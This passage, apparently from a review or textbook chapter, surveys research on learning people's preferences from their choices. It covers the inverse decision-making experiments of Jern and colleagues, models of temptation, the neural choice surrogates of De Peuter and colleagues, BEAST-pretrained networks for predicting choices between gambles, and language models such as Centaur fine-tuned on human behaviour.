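| Eggplant | Cheese | 88% | 50% | 64% |
| Eggplant | Cheese and a cookie | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Eggplant and a cookie | Cheese | 95% | 73% | 57% |

Her order is stronger evidence that she likes eggplant if she gave up a cookie to get it, and weaker evidence if the eggplant came with a cookie. The forward model here is only the multinomial logit, so this is ordinary preference learning with a prior. The approach differs from ordinary preference learning when the forward model includes more of the chooser's mental processes.

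### How people read each other's choices

Jern, Lucas and Kemp, in *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, tested whether people follow this logic when they guess what others like. They gave 43 students 47 cards, each showing someone's choice among bags of candy. The students sorted the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked one particular candy, x. On average, the card showing someone who took x alone and turned down a bag of four other candies ranked highest, and the cards showing people who had only one bag to take ranked lowest.

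The researchers ranked the same cards by the utility of x that the multinomial logit implies, with a Gaussian prior under which nearly everyone likes candy. The predicted positions differed from the students' average positions by 2.3 places. Rankings that used only part of Bayes' rule were much less accurate. Ranking the cards by how likely the choice would be for someone who liked x best gave an error of 17.8 places, because a person with only one bag available is certain to take it whatever she likes. Ranking them by how surprising the choice was gave an error of 7.0 places.

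The main competing models used visible features of each decision and no theory of the chooser. Jern and colleagues listed ten such features, including the number of candies in the chosen bag and the number of bags turned down. One model took a weighted sum of the features, and another sorted the cards by one feature at a time in a fixed order of priority. For most students, both models needed at least four features to match the logit's accuracy. For 14 of the 41 students in the analysis, the weighted sum could not match it even with all ten. The logit's short description of the chooser made a long list of features unnecessary, as a useful inductive bias should.

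The approach did less well when the options were unpleasant. Other students sorted the same choices, now between sets of electric shocks, by how tolerable the person seemed to find a shock at one place on the body. The researchers kept 39 of these students and grouped those with similar rankings. The logit best explained the rankings of two groups totaling 20 students, although one group seemed to judge how tolerable the shock was in itself and the other whether it was more tolerable than the rest. Simple features better explained the rankings of another nine students, and the remaining ten belonged to no group.

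The experiment shows that people interpret choices roughly as if they had a model of the chooser, which makes it reasonable to give a machine one. It doesn't show that people's inferences are right, because the cards didn't reflect any real person's tastes against which to check them.

### Temptation and false beliefs

A noisy utility maximiser makes random errors, but Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, consider people whose errors are systematic. Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit makes the same error each time, so a learner that treats errors as random will conclude that he wants to smoke.

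Evans and colleagues represent temptation by hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome by 1 + k × delay. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so a person takes $100 today instead. But $110 in 31 days counts as slightly more than $100 in 30 days, so the same person prefers to wait when both payments are a month off, then takes the $100 once the month has passed.

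Suppose a donut gives a walker 6 units of pleasure at once and 2 units of regret one step later, for a net total of 4. A vegetarian café gives her 3 units of pleasure at once and 5 one step later, for a total of 8, and lies two steps beyond the donut store. From five steps before the store, the donut is worth 0.71 to her and the café 0.93, so she sets off for the café. At the store's door, the donut is worth 5 and the café 2.25, so her preference reverses. Evans and colleagues call a walker naive if she doesn't foresee this reversal, and she ends up eating a donut. A sophisticated walker foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the store.

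To infer preferences, the researchers consider every combination of utilities, beliefs about which places are open, strength of discounting, amount of random error, and type of walker (naive, sophisticated or without discounting). They compute how likely the observed walk is under each combination and apply Bayes' rule. In one example, the learner sees the walker eat at the donut store twice and take the long way round to the vegetarian café once. A model without temptation infers that she prefers donuts and attributes the café meal to chance. When the model includes temptation, the probability that she prefers the café is 0.59. She may have taken the detour to avoid the donut store, and giving in to temptation can explain the two donut meals.

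Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 27 of them (54%) also said that the walker preferred the café. Guessing would often produce a number that high. The result counts against the idea that people simply count meals, but it is weak support for this particular model of temptation.

A false belief can also explain the walker's choice. If a noodle shop on the long route is closed, the walker may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. The researchers left open what the walker knew and asked people to explain the walk in their own words. People mentioned mistaken beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. The model gave its highest scores to the same three kinds of explanation. A few choices aren't enough to tell which is right, and an advantage of the Bayesian approach is that its output shows this uncertainty.

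The examples involve a few restaurants on a small grid, where a computer can check every combination. They also use human judgement as the standard of correctness, and Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority.

### A chooser with imperfect perception

Preference learning may still work when a buyer changes her mind because a decoy appears. Such context effects could mean that she has no stable preferences to infer, but Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) argue in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* that she may have them. Their chooser always wants the same things but can't perceive exactly how good each option is. De Peuter and colleagues (2024) built a preference learner on this idea. In their version, a choice takes four steps.

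1. The chooser estimates the total utility of each option. Each estimate is off by a random amount, whose standard deviation is the calculation noise.
2. For every attribute and every pair of options, she notes which option is higher, or that the two are about equal. With a small probability, she instead notes one of the three possible answers at random.
3. She combines both kinds of information with her knowledge of what options are usually like, and works out the expected utility of each one.
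4. She picks the option with the highest expected utility.

The toasters from the attraction effect show how a decoy matters to such a person. Quality and cheapness each range from 0 to 12, with all values equally common, and utility is the average of the two. Toaster A scores 8 for quality and 4 for cheapness, and toaster B scores 4 for quality and 8 for cheapness, so both have a utility of 6. Suppose the chooser's own estimates are too noisy to be useful, and she knows only that A is better made and B is cheaper. The higher of two random values between 0 and 12 averages 8 and the lower averages 4, so she expects a utility of 6 from each toaster.

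Now the shop adds the decoy D = (7, 3). The highest, middle and lowest of three random values average 9, 6 and 3. Toaster A is best on quality and second on cheapness, so she expects (9 + 6)/2 = 7.5 from it. She expects (3 + 9)/2 = 6 from B and (6 + 3)/2 = 4.5 from D, so she chooses A. Her reasoning is sensible because, across random sets of three toasters, a toaster with A's ranks is better on average than one with B's. But in this set A and B are equally good, so she is wrong to prefer A.

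In simulations by Howes and colleagues, the attraction effect vanished when there was no calculation noise, because comparisons add no information to exact estimates. With noise, a chooser who used both estimates and comparisons earned more than one who used only estimates. After adjusting three parameters, the researchers reproduced the results of an experiment with gambles, such as an 83% chance of $12 against a 67% chance of $15, to within 1.2 percentage points on average. When they fitted the model to only part of the data, it still predicted preference reversals in the right conditions, but the predicted reversals were larger than those people showed.

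The compromise effect depends on how the attributes combine into utility. Adding toaster E = (12, 0) to A and B makes A second on both attributes. If utility is the average of the attributes, comparisons alone give all three toasters an expected utility of 6. If it is the product, as when a gamble's value is its probability times its payoff, A gets 6 × 6 = 36, while B and E each get 9 × 3 = 27. De Peuter and colleagues used weighted sums for all their data on human choices, so a compromise effect in those data would need another source, such as prices skewed by a few very expensive options.

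### Two networks in place of two impossible sums

To infer preferences from this model, a researcher needs the probability of each choice for any candidate weights. But the researcher sees only the options and the pick, and has to average over everything the chooser might have perceived:

P(choice | options, weights, θ) = the average, over all possible estimates and comparisons, of 1 if the choice has the highest expected utility given them, and 0 otherwise.

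Here θ stands for the calculation noise, the error rate of the comparisons, and the margins within which attributes count as equal. That average contains another, because the chooser's expected utilities are themselves averages over all the sets of options that could have produced what she perceived.

Howes and colleagues built a table of about 1.26 billion possible perceptions for three gambles with two attributes each, and filled it using between one and fifty billion simulated sets. A preference learner would need a new table for every candidate set of weights. Such tables are infeasible for larger problems, since six cars with 21 attributes allow 315 comparisons with three possible answers each, or about 10^150 patterns of answers.

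De Peuter and colleagues trained two neural networks to approximate these averages. They drew weights, values of θ and sets of options at random, computed the true utilities and simulated the chooser's noisy perceptions. The first network learned to predict the true utilities from the perceptions, the weights and θ. They trained it to minimise squared error, which makes the average the best prediction. If the same perceptions come from a utility of 4 half the time and 8 half the time, the best prediction is 6, which is the expected utility the chooser needs. The network therefore learns the inner average without anyone computing it directly.

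The second network learned the outer average. The researchers simulated a pick for each random set by taking the option with the highest value from the utility network. They then trained the second network to predict these picks from the options, the weights and θ, without the perceptions. This network, which the researchers call a computationally rational choice surrogate, outputs an approximate probability for each option. The researchers could then fit the weights and θ, a few interpretable numbers, to human choices in the usual way, by adjusting them in small steps that improve the fit. This fitting did not change the networks' internal weights.

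On sets of three gambles, the utility network ranked the options in the same order as the original simulation 92% of the time. The surrogate also reproduced the range of reversal rates in the original model, although its rates changed less as the calculation noise varied.

In *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) apply much the same technique to movements, where a person responds with an amount, such as how hard to throw. Their network took 10 minutes to train, and inferring one person's parameters from 60 trials then took 10 seconds. They also examine how different beliefs and costs can produce similar behaviour, a problem that faster computation does not solve. For example, a thrower who keeps falling short may expect targets to be near or may be saving effort.

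De Peuter and colleagues also built a hybrid of their surrogate and the linear context logit. The surrogate compares quality with quality and price with price, but it can't represent a buyer who cares more about quality when prices are high. The linear context logit can represent such a buyer, so the hybrid uses the average attributes of the choice set to adjust the weights before passing them to the surrogate.

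### Predicting choices on four data sets

The researchers compared the models on human choices. In the hotel data, each participant chose once among three hotels described by price and rating, in sets built to produce the attraction, compromise and similarity effects. In the district data, people judged which of two voting districts looked more compact, and the models used six geometric measures. In the car data, people chose among six hypothetical alternative-fuel vehicles. In the property data, participants ranked three rental properties by value for money, and the researchers treated the top-ranked one as the choice.

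The table shows the negative log-likelihood on held-out choices, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. The totals depend on the number of choices in each data set, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Data | Bradley-Terry | Linear context logit | Surrogate | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
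| Properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The hybrid predicted significantly better than the Bradley-Terry model and the linear context logit on hotels, districts and properties. On hotels, it did no better than the surrogate alone. The salient-feature model of Bower and Balzano hardly differed from the Bradley-Terry model on any of the four datasets.

These differences are statistically reliable but small. On hotels, the geometric mean of the probability that a model assigned to the option a person chose was 39% for the Bradley-Terry model, 40% for the linear context logit and 41% for the surrogate, compared with 33% for guessing. On districts, it ranged from 53% to 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

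The linear context logit had the best score on cars, although its lead over the surrogate was not significant. De Peuter and colleagues attribute this result to a shortage of training data. Some features of the cars depended on the participant, such as the price relative to income, so the researchers couldn't generate realistic new sets and had to train on those in the survey. Another possible reason is that, as with the truck buyers, the vehicles on offer revealed something about the chooser. A model that adjusts its weights to the average car can use this information even if the other cars didn't influence anyone's choice.

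The surrogate and the hybrid are also harder to fit. Fitting can get stuck at a mediocre solution, so the researchers ran it from up to 50 starting points and kept the result that did best on a held-out part of the training data. In a check on one test set from each of the four data sets, individual fits of the surrogate did worse on average than the linear context logit in every data set.

### Recovering preferences from the same choices

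The main purpose of modelling the chooser is to infer preferences, not to predict choices. For the districts, De Peuter and colleagues could also test the inferred weights, because small groups of participants in the original study had ranked six larger sets of districts by compactness. They inferred weights from all the pairwise choices, ranked each set by the resulting utilities and compared that ranking with the participants' ranking. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

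| Model | Tau without regularisation | Tau with regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.162 | none used |
| Salient features | 0.217 | none used |
| Linear context logit | −0.36 | 0.286 |
| Surrogate | −0.17 | 0.622 |
| Hybrid | −0.04 | 0.525 |

When regularised with penalties or priors on the parameters that describe how people choose, the surrogate put about 81% of pairs in the same order as the participants, compared with about 64% for the linear context logit and 58% for the Bradley-Terry model. The surrogate predicted district choices worse than the linear context logit, but its weights agreed much better with people's direct rankings of districts. If that result holds up, choosing a model by predictive accuracy alone can mean choosing the wrong one for learning preferences.

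However, the two results come from different fits. The researchers measured prediction without regularisation, and in that setting the surrogate ranked districts worse than chance and worse than the plain Bradley-Terry model did. They suspect that participants had different ideas of compactness, and that flexible models fitted these disagreements as context effects. To prevent this, they penalised the matrix of context effects in the linear context logit and placed new priors on the surrogate's error rate, calculation noise and margins. They tuned all of these on one of the six rankings they also used for the test. Both kinds of model had this advantage, but the surrogate had more settings to tune.

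The new prior on calculation noise also makes the result harder to interpret. It holds the noise close to 25, while the utilities can't have a standard deviation above about 2.5, because the six measures are standardised and the squared weights add up to one. Taken literally, this describes someone who learns almost nothing from her overall estimates and goes by which district is ahead on each measure, much as in tallying but with unequal weights. The noise values the paper lists for training the district networks also almost never come near 25. Unless the researchers retrained the networks, the surrogate was extrapolating, and its output may not have followed the theory of the chooser. The high tau is therefore promising evidence for this fitted model but weaker evidence for the psychology behind it.

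### Twenty-five questions per person

A prior should help most when data are scarce. The property data contain between 530 and 1,060 choices per participant, so De Peuter and colleagues could use them to simulate short interviews with 75 people. At each step, the computer selected the recorded question whose answer was expected to be most informative about that person's parameters, then used the recorded answer to update the estimates. After up to 25 questions, they measured how well each model predicted the participant's remaining choices.

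The surrogate and the hybrid predicted significantly better than all the other models from the first answer on, and the hybrid did slightly better than the surrogate. The linear context logit, which had come close to both when it could learn from hundreds of choices, fell well behind. With only two attributes, the surrogate has five free parameters and the linear context logit six, so having one fewer parameter can hardly explain the gap. The surrogate has some context effects built in, which the linear context logit has to learn from each person's answers.

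This is the paper's best evidence that a theory of the chooser reduces the amount of data needed, but it concerns predicting choices rather than inferring preferences. The task could also have tested inferred preferences, because the instructions defined value as the difference between the rent and what the participant thought the property was worth, so we know the weights participants were supposed to use.

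The method is still too slow for a live interview. With the surrogate, the 25 questions took about 20 hours of computing per participant, compared with 8 seconds for the Bradley-Terry model. The linear context logit took 28 hours, so the surrogate is not the only cause. For the more complex models, the computer had to track up to five million candidate combinations of parameters.

### Simulated designers and other limits

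De Peuter and colleagues also tried the surrogate on three practical tasks: designing the front of a car to withstand crashes, designing a drainage network and planning the synthesis of chemicals. In the two design tasks, the method made good recommendations after about ten questions. In the chemistry task, the planner's top suggestions suited the user better than those of a standard program with a fixed utility function. But the users were simulations that chose exactly as the surrogate predicts. The results show that the method can recover preferences when its theory of the chooser is correct, but not how well it would work with real engineers or chemists.

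Each surrogate works for only one size of choice set, so a network trained on sets of three can't handle a pair. Training also requires many realistic sets, as the car data showed. The researchers had more than 21,000 real districts to draw on. Training the two networks took 44 hours for the districts and two hours for the hotels.

The model's comparisons also assume that everyone orders the values of an attribute the same way. That is safe for prices but less so for moral choices. In *Ethical choice reversals*, Hao and Lewis (2024) found attraction effects in dilemmas between different people's interests, including some with non-numerical attributes whose values had no agreed order. Participants ranked these values differently, which partly explained why the effect varied between people and between dilemmas. A learner for such choices would have to infer each person's ranking as well as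 their weights.

De Peuter and colleagues suggest handling disagreement between people by giving each choice its own utility function, drawn from an unknown distribution. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger, 2026) pursues a related goal by training a model to predict a distribution of preferences from features of the situation, where existing methods typically return a single estimate.

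Another recent model, *DeepHalo* (2026), learns context effects without simulating the chooser. It uses a neural network whose structure reflects how combinations of options can affect one another. When the options have no features, it can approximate any pattern of context-dependent choice. This generality lets it fit behaviour that De Peuter's theory rules out, but it starts with less information about what people are likely to do, which is a disadvantage when each person answers only 25 questions.

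Cousins and colleagues object that earlier models that paired neural networks with cognitive theories learned largely uninterpretable decision processes. This objection applies less to the surrogate, because its weights, noise and margins keep the meaning they have in the theory. This is true only if the network imitates the theory faithfully, so researchers need to check its accuracy at the parameter values they end up using.

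Applying the surrogate to chatbot answers would require describing each answer by a list of features. De Peuter and colleagues point out that this would leave out the work of reading and interpreting the answers. A person who prefers the worse of two long answers may have weighed their merits badly, or may have skipped a paragraph that contained a mistake. The model has no step in which a chooser overlooks part of an option.

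## Pretraining a network on choices generated by a theory

De Peuter's surrogate network stayed fixed after learning from simulated choices, so human choices could not correct a mistake in the theory of the chooser. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) also train a network on simulated choices first, but then update all its weights using human choices.

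They worked on choices between gambles. A gamble is a list of payoffs and their probabilities, so a few numbers describe it completely. Psychologists also have theories of how people choose between gambles, and these theories make numerical predictions. For example, most people would rather get $0 for certain than take an even chance of winning or losing $100, although both pay the same on average. The method has three steps.

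1. Generate a large number of gamble pairs, and use a theory to compute the share of people who should choose each gamble.
2. Train a neural network to reproduce these shares.
3. Continue the training on the far smaller set of pairs for which human choices exist. This is called fine-tuning.

Bourgin and colleagues call the network after the second step a cognitive model prior. They generated about 100,000 pairs in the format of a 2015 prediction competition and 85,000 in the format of its 2018 successor, leaving out any pair that appeared in either competition.

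### BEAST and its four tendencies

The theory was BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools, which Ido Erev and colleagues published in 2017. A person chooses gamble A over gamble B if

(BEV_A − BEV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + e > 0.

BEV is the person's best estimate of a gamble's average payoff, and e is a random error. ST is the value the gamble gets when the person imagines how it might turn out. People imagine outcomes in biased ways, and BEAST includes four tendencies:

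- assuming the worst outcome of each gamble
- treating all outcomes as equally likely
- attending to whether an outcome is a gain or a loss
- preferring the gamble that is less likely to cause immediate regret

Suppose someone can take either $10 for certain or a gamble with a 90% chance of winning $12 and a 10% chance of losing $4. The gamble pays $10.40 on average, so the first term slightly favours it. It also pays more than $10 nine times in ten, so it is less likely to cause regret. The other three tendencies favour the $10. The gamble's worst outcome is a loss, its two outcomes would average only $4 if they were equally likely, and the $10 is always a gain.

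### Why starting weights act as a prior

A network learns by changing its weights in small steps that reduce its error. During fine-tuning, Bourgin and colleagues used a step size a thousand times smaller than in pretraining, so the weights stayed close to the values learned from the theory's choices.

The effect is easiest to see with a single weight w. Suppose the error on human choices is ½ × h × (w − w\*)², where w\* fits those choices best and h measures how much the choices reveal about this weight. Starting from w₀ and taking T steps of size s gives

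w_T − w\* = (1 − s × h)^T × (w₀ − w\*).

A Gaussian prior centred on w₀, with a penalty of λ, gives a similar result:

w − w\* = λ / (λ + h) × (w₀ − w\*).

Suppose training takes 100 steps of size 0.01 and the Gaussian prior has a penalty of 1. If h is 10, almost none of the gap between w₀ and w\* remains after the steps, while 9% remains under the Gaussian prior. If h is 0.01, 99% remains in both cases. If h is zero, human choices don't move the weight, so it keeps the value that the theory gave it.

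A few choices leave many directions in the network's weight space undetermined. An ordinary penalty sets the weights to zero in those directions, whereas pretraining keeps the values learned from the theory. The formulas are only a rough guide to real networks, because the weights interact. Bourgin and colleagues suggested adding an explicit squared penalty centred on the pretrained weights but did not test it.

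### Results in two competitions

Entrants in both competitions predicted the share of people who would choose each gamble, and their score was the mean squared error of those predictions. The table shows that error multiplied by 100.

| Method | 2015 problems | 2018 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network without theory | 7.39 | not reported |
| BEAST | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Competition winner | 0.88 | 0.57 |
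| Best earlier ensemble using BEAST | 0.70 | not reported |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned network | 0.53 | 0.48 |

On the 2015 problems, the network without theory was typically off by about 27 percentage points, and the pretrained network by about 7. The fine-tuning data covered 90 pairs of gambles in 2015 and 210 in 2018, far too few for a network to learn from scratch how people choose between gambles.

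The lead over the best rivals is less certain. Both competitions had ended, so the test answers were public, and Bourgin and colleagues tried about 20,000 network settings before choosing one. They warn that researchers can end up tuning their models to a public test set, and that small test sets are unreliable. When they repeatedly drew sets of 210 problems from a larger collection, BEAST's error varied widely between sets.

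### When the prior pays

That larger collection is choices13k, which Bourgin and colleagues gathered through the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk. It contains 242,879 human judgments on 13,006 pairs of gambles, an average of 16 people per pair. They set aside a fifth of the pairs for testing and trained networks on varying amounts of the rest, with and without pretraining on BEAST.

| Share of training data | Approximate number of pairs | Reduction in error from pretraining |
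|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.023 (from 0.039 to 0.016) |
| 25% | 2,600 | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 5,200 | 0.0003 |
| 75% | 7,800 | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 10,400 | 0.00002 (from 0.00947 to 0.00945) |

With 4% of the data, the pretrained network had an error of 0.0138, slightly lower than that of a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on all of it. With the full data set, pretraining no longer meaningfully improved accuracy, but the pretrained network still needed fewer passes through the data to reach a similar accuracy.

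A prior of this kind is therefore useful when human choices are scarce. About 100 pairs, each answered by 16 people, is still far more data than a preference learner gets from one person. The networks also predicted a group's average behaviour, so we can't tell from the table how many choices one person would have to make before the prior stopped helping.

The gap may also have vanished because both networks were close to the best score possible with these data. The share of 16 people who pick a gamble is a noisy measurement. If the true share is 50% and each person chooses five times, sampling noise alone adds between 0.003 and 0.016 to the squared error, depending on how consistent each person is.

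### Giving the theory to the learner as an input

A learning algorithm can also take a theory's predictions as an additional feature. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the 2018 competition, in which 20 teams submitted models to predict choices on 60 new problems. The winners, who included Bourgin, used gradient-boosted trees, an algorithm that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The inputs were the numbers describing the gambles, BEAST's prediction, and 13 hand-made features that expressed BEAST's separate mechanisms. This method was later called BEAST-GB.

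Plonsky and colleagues score each model by how many people's choices a researcher would have to average to predict the next person's choices better than the model does. The winner scored 23.7. A psychological model built on BEAST, without any machine learning, came second with 22.7, and the difference was not statistically significant. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th with 15.2. Adding theory to machine learning therefore improved the score much more than adding machine learning to theory.

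The choice of theory also mattered. On problems where people received no feedback about outcomes, Plonsky and colleagues gave a random forest the predictions of one theory at a time. Its error was 0.0092 with BEAST's predictions and 0.0190 with those of a version of prospect theory, the best-known account of risky choice, in which losses weigh more than gains and people distort probabilities. With the priority heuristic, which compares gambles on one property at a time, the error was 0.0375. The forest predicted better than each theory did alone, and it improved most on the heuristic, whose own error was 0.238. But with 182 training problems, it still did not predict well when given a poor theory. BEAST had some advantage because its developers had fitted it to additional problems.

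The later journal article, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), argues that theory can help even when data are plentiful and the theory alone performs badly. On choices13k, by contrast, pretraining stopped helping. The difference may arise because a theory used as a feature stays available to the algorithm throughout training, whereas enough data can overwrite the starting weights set by pretraining.

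### Letting the data fill in a theory

Theory can also restrict what a network is able to learn. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, applied this idea to 9,831 pairs of gambles. Their simplest learned model follows expected utility theory, in which the value of a gamble is

V = the sum over outcomes i of p_i × u(x_i).

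Here x_i is a payoff and p_i its probability. Economists usually assume a formula for the utility function u, but Peterson and colleagues had a small network learn its shape. In the next model, which follows prospect theory, a second network learned how people distort the probabilities. They then removed further restrictions until a network could combine all the information about both gambles in any way.

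Expected utility with a learned u correctly predicted which gamble most people chose 81.4% of the time, the prospect theory model 82.3%, and the unrestricted network 84.8%. Letting the value of one gamble depend on the other reduced error more than any other single change. BEAST predicted better than the unrestricted network when data were scarce and worse when they were plentiful.

Peterson and colleagues then looked for the kinds of problem where prospect theory predicted choices worst compared with the unrestricted network. In many of these, every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other. They used this to build a mixture of theories, with two utility functions and two ways of distorting probabilities. Two networks take both gambles as input and set the weight on each function. If one gamble is plainly worse, the model doesn't use these functions and predicts that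 a fixed share of people will choose it.

The mixture has two utility functions, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that gives losses more weight. It was right 84.2% of the time and needed less data than the unrestricted network. Psychological structure was still useful with nearly 10,000 problems, even though pretraining on BEAST's predictions made almost no difference by then.

### More data from less careful choosers

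A network trained on a large data set can still predict choices poorly in other settings. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) trained networks on either the 2015 laboratory data or choices13k and tested them on both. All the networks in the table use Bourgin and colleagues' design, and the figures are mean squared error multiplied by 100.

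| Training | Laboratory test problems | Online test problems |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST, then laboratory choices | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| BEAST, then online choices | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| Online choices only | 1.94 | 1.30 |
| BEAST, then laboratory choices, plus a model of noise | 1.43 | 1.53 |

Each network did much worse on the other group of people. The groups differed most clearly when one gamble dominated the other. For instance, one gamble pays $12, $14 or $96 with probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%, and the other pays $12, $90 or $96 with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 85%. The first is at least as likely as the second to pay any given amount or more, so nobody who wants more money has a reason to take the second. The share of people choosing the dominant gamble was usually between 84% and 100% in the laboratory and between 62% and 97% online.

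Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants chose less carefully than the laboratory participants. To model this, they adjusted the laboratory network's predictions by assuming that some online participants guessed while the rest chose as in the laboratory, but with more noise. In the best fit, 27.6% of online participants guessed, and the log-odds of everyone else's choices were multiplied by 0.62. If 95% of laboratory participants would choose a gamble, this model predicts that about 76% would choose it online. With only two additional parameters, it closed more than half of the gap between the laboratory network and the networks trained on choices13k.

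The table also shows that pretraining helps more than tests on choices13k alone would suggest. After training on all the online data, the network pretrained with BEAST had an error of 1.38 on laboratory problems, compared with 1.94 without pretraining. With a second network design, the improvement was smaller, from 2.01 to 1.83. A prior can therefore still help when there are thousands of problems to train on, if the people to be predicted differ from those who supplied the data. But BEAST's developers built it for laboratory experiments like these, so another theory might not transfer as well.

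### How a wrong theory shows itself

The theory is easiest to check before fine-tuning, when the network's errors on human choices still come mostly from the theory. BEAST's error (again multiplied by 100) was 0.98 on the laboratory test problems and 2.53 on the online ones, so the theory missed something about the online choices.

A researcher can then train a second network from random weights on the same human choices and compare the two as the amount of data grows. If the theory is useful, the pretrained network starts ahead and the other gradually catches up, as happened with choices13k. If the theory is misleading, some of the human choices go toward correcting what the pretrained network learned from it, and that network may fall behind. A comparison at only one data set size can miss these trends.

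It also helps to see which predictions fine-tuning has changed. If nearly all of them have moved towards 50%, noisy choosers are a likely cause. If they have changed mainly for one kind of problem, such as gambles with possible losses, the theory is probably wrong about that kind. Thomas and colleagues used regressions to explain where the laboratory and online networks disagreed. The raw payoffs and probabilities explained 12% of the variance in the disagreement. Adding features such as the difference in average payoff and whether one gamble dominated the other raised this to 58%. They could not easily identify these features with a standard automatic method for explaining networks, so they still needed psychological knowledge.

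Fine-tuning can't reveal the theory's errors on problems that are missing from the human data. If nobody in the data faced a possible loss, the network's predictions about losses still come largely from the theory. Close agreement with the theory after fine-tuning could therefore mean that the theory is accurate or that the data were too few to correct it. The predictions of the 2018 competition winner had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's, and Plonsky and colleagues use this to explain the winner's predictions in BEAST's terms. This is reasonable because BEAST also predicted the new test problems well.

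### Centaur and its smaller relatives

The networks described so far accept only gambles written as a fixed list of numbers. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) extends the method to gambles described in words, and one version pretrains models on 20,000 numerical choices labelled by BEAST. A language model can process a description of almost any experiment and has already learned a great deal about people from text, so its pretrained weights can replace a theory's predictions.

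*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model with 70 billion parameters fine-tuned on Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The paper reports that Centaur predicted the behaviour of new participants better than existing cognitive models did. It also generalised to experiments with new cover stories, altered structures and new subject matter.

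Critics questioned whether Centaur uses the content of an experiment. People often repeat themselves, so a model can score well by continuing the pattern of someone's earlier choices. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, summarise two critiques from 2025, by Xie and Zhu and by Liu and Ding. Each pair tested only four experiments and found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when they removed the instructions or left only the record of past choices.

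Oh and Gobet fine-tuned 14 smaller language models on the same data and ran a broader test on at least 27 experiments. They kept the layout of each description but replaced the details of the options and outcomes with placeholders. This destroyed about 76% of the information the models had learned, so past choices alone can't explain their performance. The result doesn't show that the models choose the way people do, and Oh and Gobet don't regard them as theories of cognition. They propose using the models to estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment, so that theorists can see how much room for improvement is left.

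Model size hardly affected how well the models predicted new participants' choices in familiar experiments. Before fine-tuning, a model with 0.6 billion parameters assigned a typical probability of 48% to the choice a person made. Fine-tuning raised this to 59%, compared with 60% for a model 23 times larger. When Oh and Gobet let fine-tuning change more of the small model, it matched their reproduction of Centaur, which has more than 100 times as many parameters.

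On 18 experiments that were not in Psych-101, larger models were clearly better. Among the eight models that Oh and Gobet compared most closely, the typical probability ranged from 36% to 45%. A language model with 14 billion parameters and no fine-tuning on human choices scored 42%, and only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat it. So training on 160 experiments gave most of the fine-tuned models no advantage on new experiments over a larger model without that training. This is a reason to test a fine-tuned model on the intended kind of choice before relying on it to learn preferences.

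### Learning from realistic problems

Researchers can also build a prior without a theory of choice or data on human choices. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning and decision making*, start from the idea that people's habits of thought suit the problems they usually meet. They had the language model Claude 2 generate thousands of realistic problems, such as predicting a person's weight from the calories they eat, and numerical examples of each. They then trained a network on these problems by meta-learning, which means the network practises on so many problems that it can learn a new one from a few examples without changing its weights.

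The researchers compared the resulting networks, which they call ERMI, with people in 15 experiments. In some of them, people repeatedly judged which of two options scored higher on a hidden quantity, and learned the right answer after each judgement. ERMI was the best of the models compared for an estimated 73% of participants when options had two attributes, and 63% when they had four. The other models included a rule that uses one attribute, a rule that weighs all attributes equally, and a similar network trained on problems from a hand-written formula. In one experiment on learning categories, ERMI was best for 43% of participants and an older model was best for 41%.

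ERMI's strategy also depended on the kind of problem it had practised on. After problems whose attributes were ranked by importance, it relied mostly on one attribute. After problems in which every attribute pointed in a known direction, it weighed them almost equally. People do the same, and both strategies resemble the heuristics that Parpart and colleagues derived from strong priors. But the network trained on the hand-written formula showed the same pattern, so the realistic problems were not needed to produce it. They instead improved the prediction of individual judgements.

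Each of these problems has a right answer, so ERMI could supply a prior on how people combine attributes but not on which attributes they value. Jagadish and colleagues also note that ERMI largely ignores limits on attention and memory, and that researchers still have to work out which features of the invented problems matter.

### Predicting a choice without knowing the preference

A network that predicts choices well also predicts people's mistakes. After training on choices13k, it correctly predicts that a sizeable minority will take the dominated gamble, although hardly anyone wants less money. A system that treated these predictions as preferences would infer that some people want less money.

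Ho and Griffiths discuss using accurate choice predictors as forward models for robots and other control systems. A robot that has to avoid bumping into someone must predict what the person will do, mistakes included. A system that acts on the person's behalf must do the inverse and infer what the person values from their choices. The networks of Bourgin and colleagues take in two gambles and return a percentage, and no part of them represents one person's values. Peterson and colleagues did fine-tune their mixture of theories to individuals, but they too tested how well it predicted choices. Its average error was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory.

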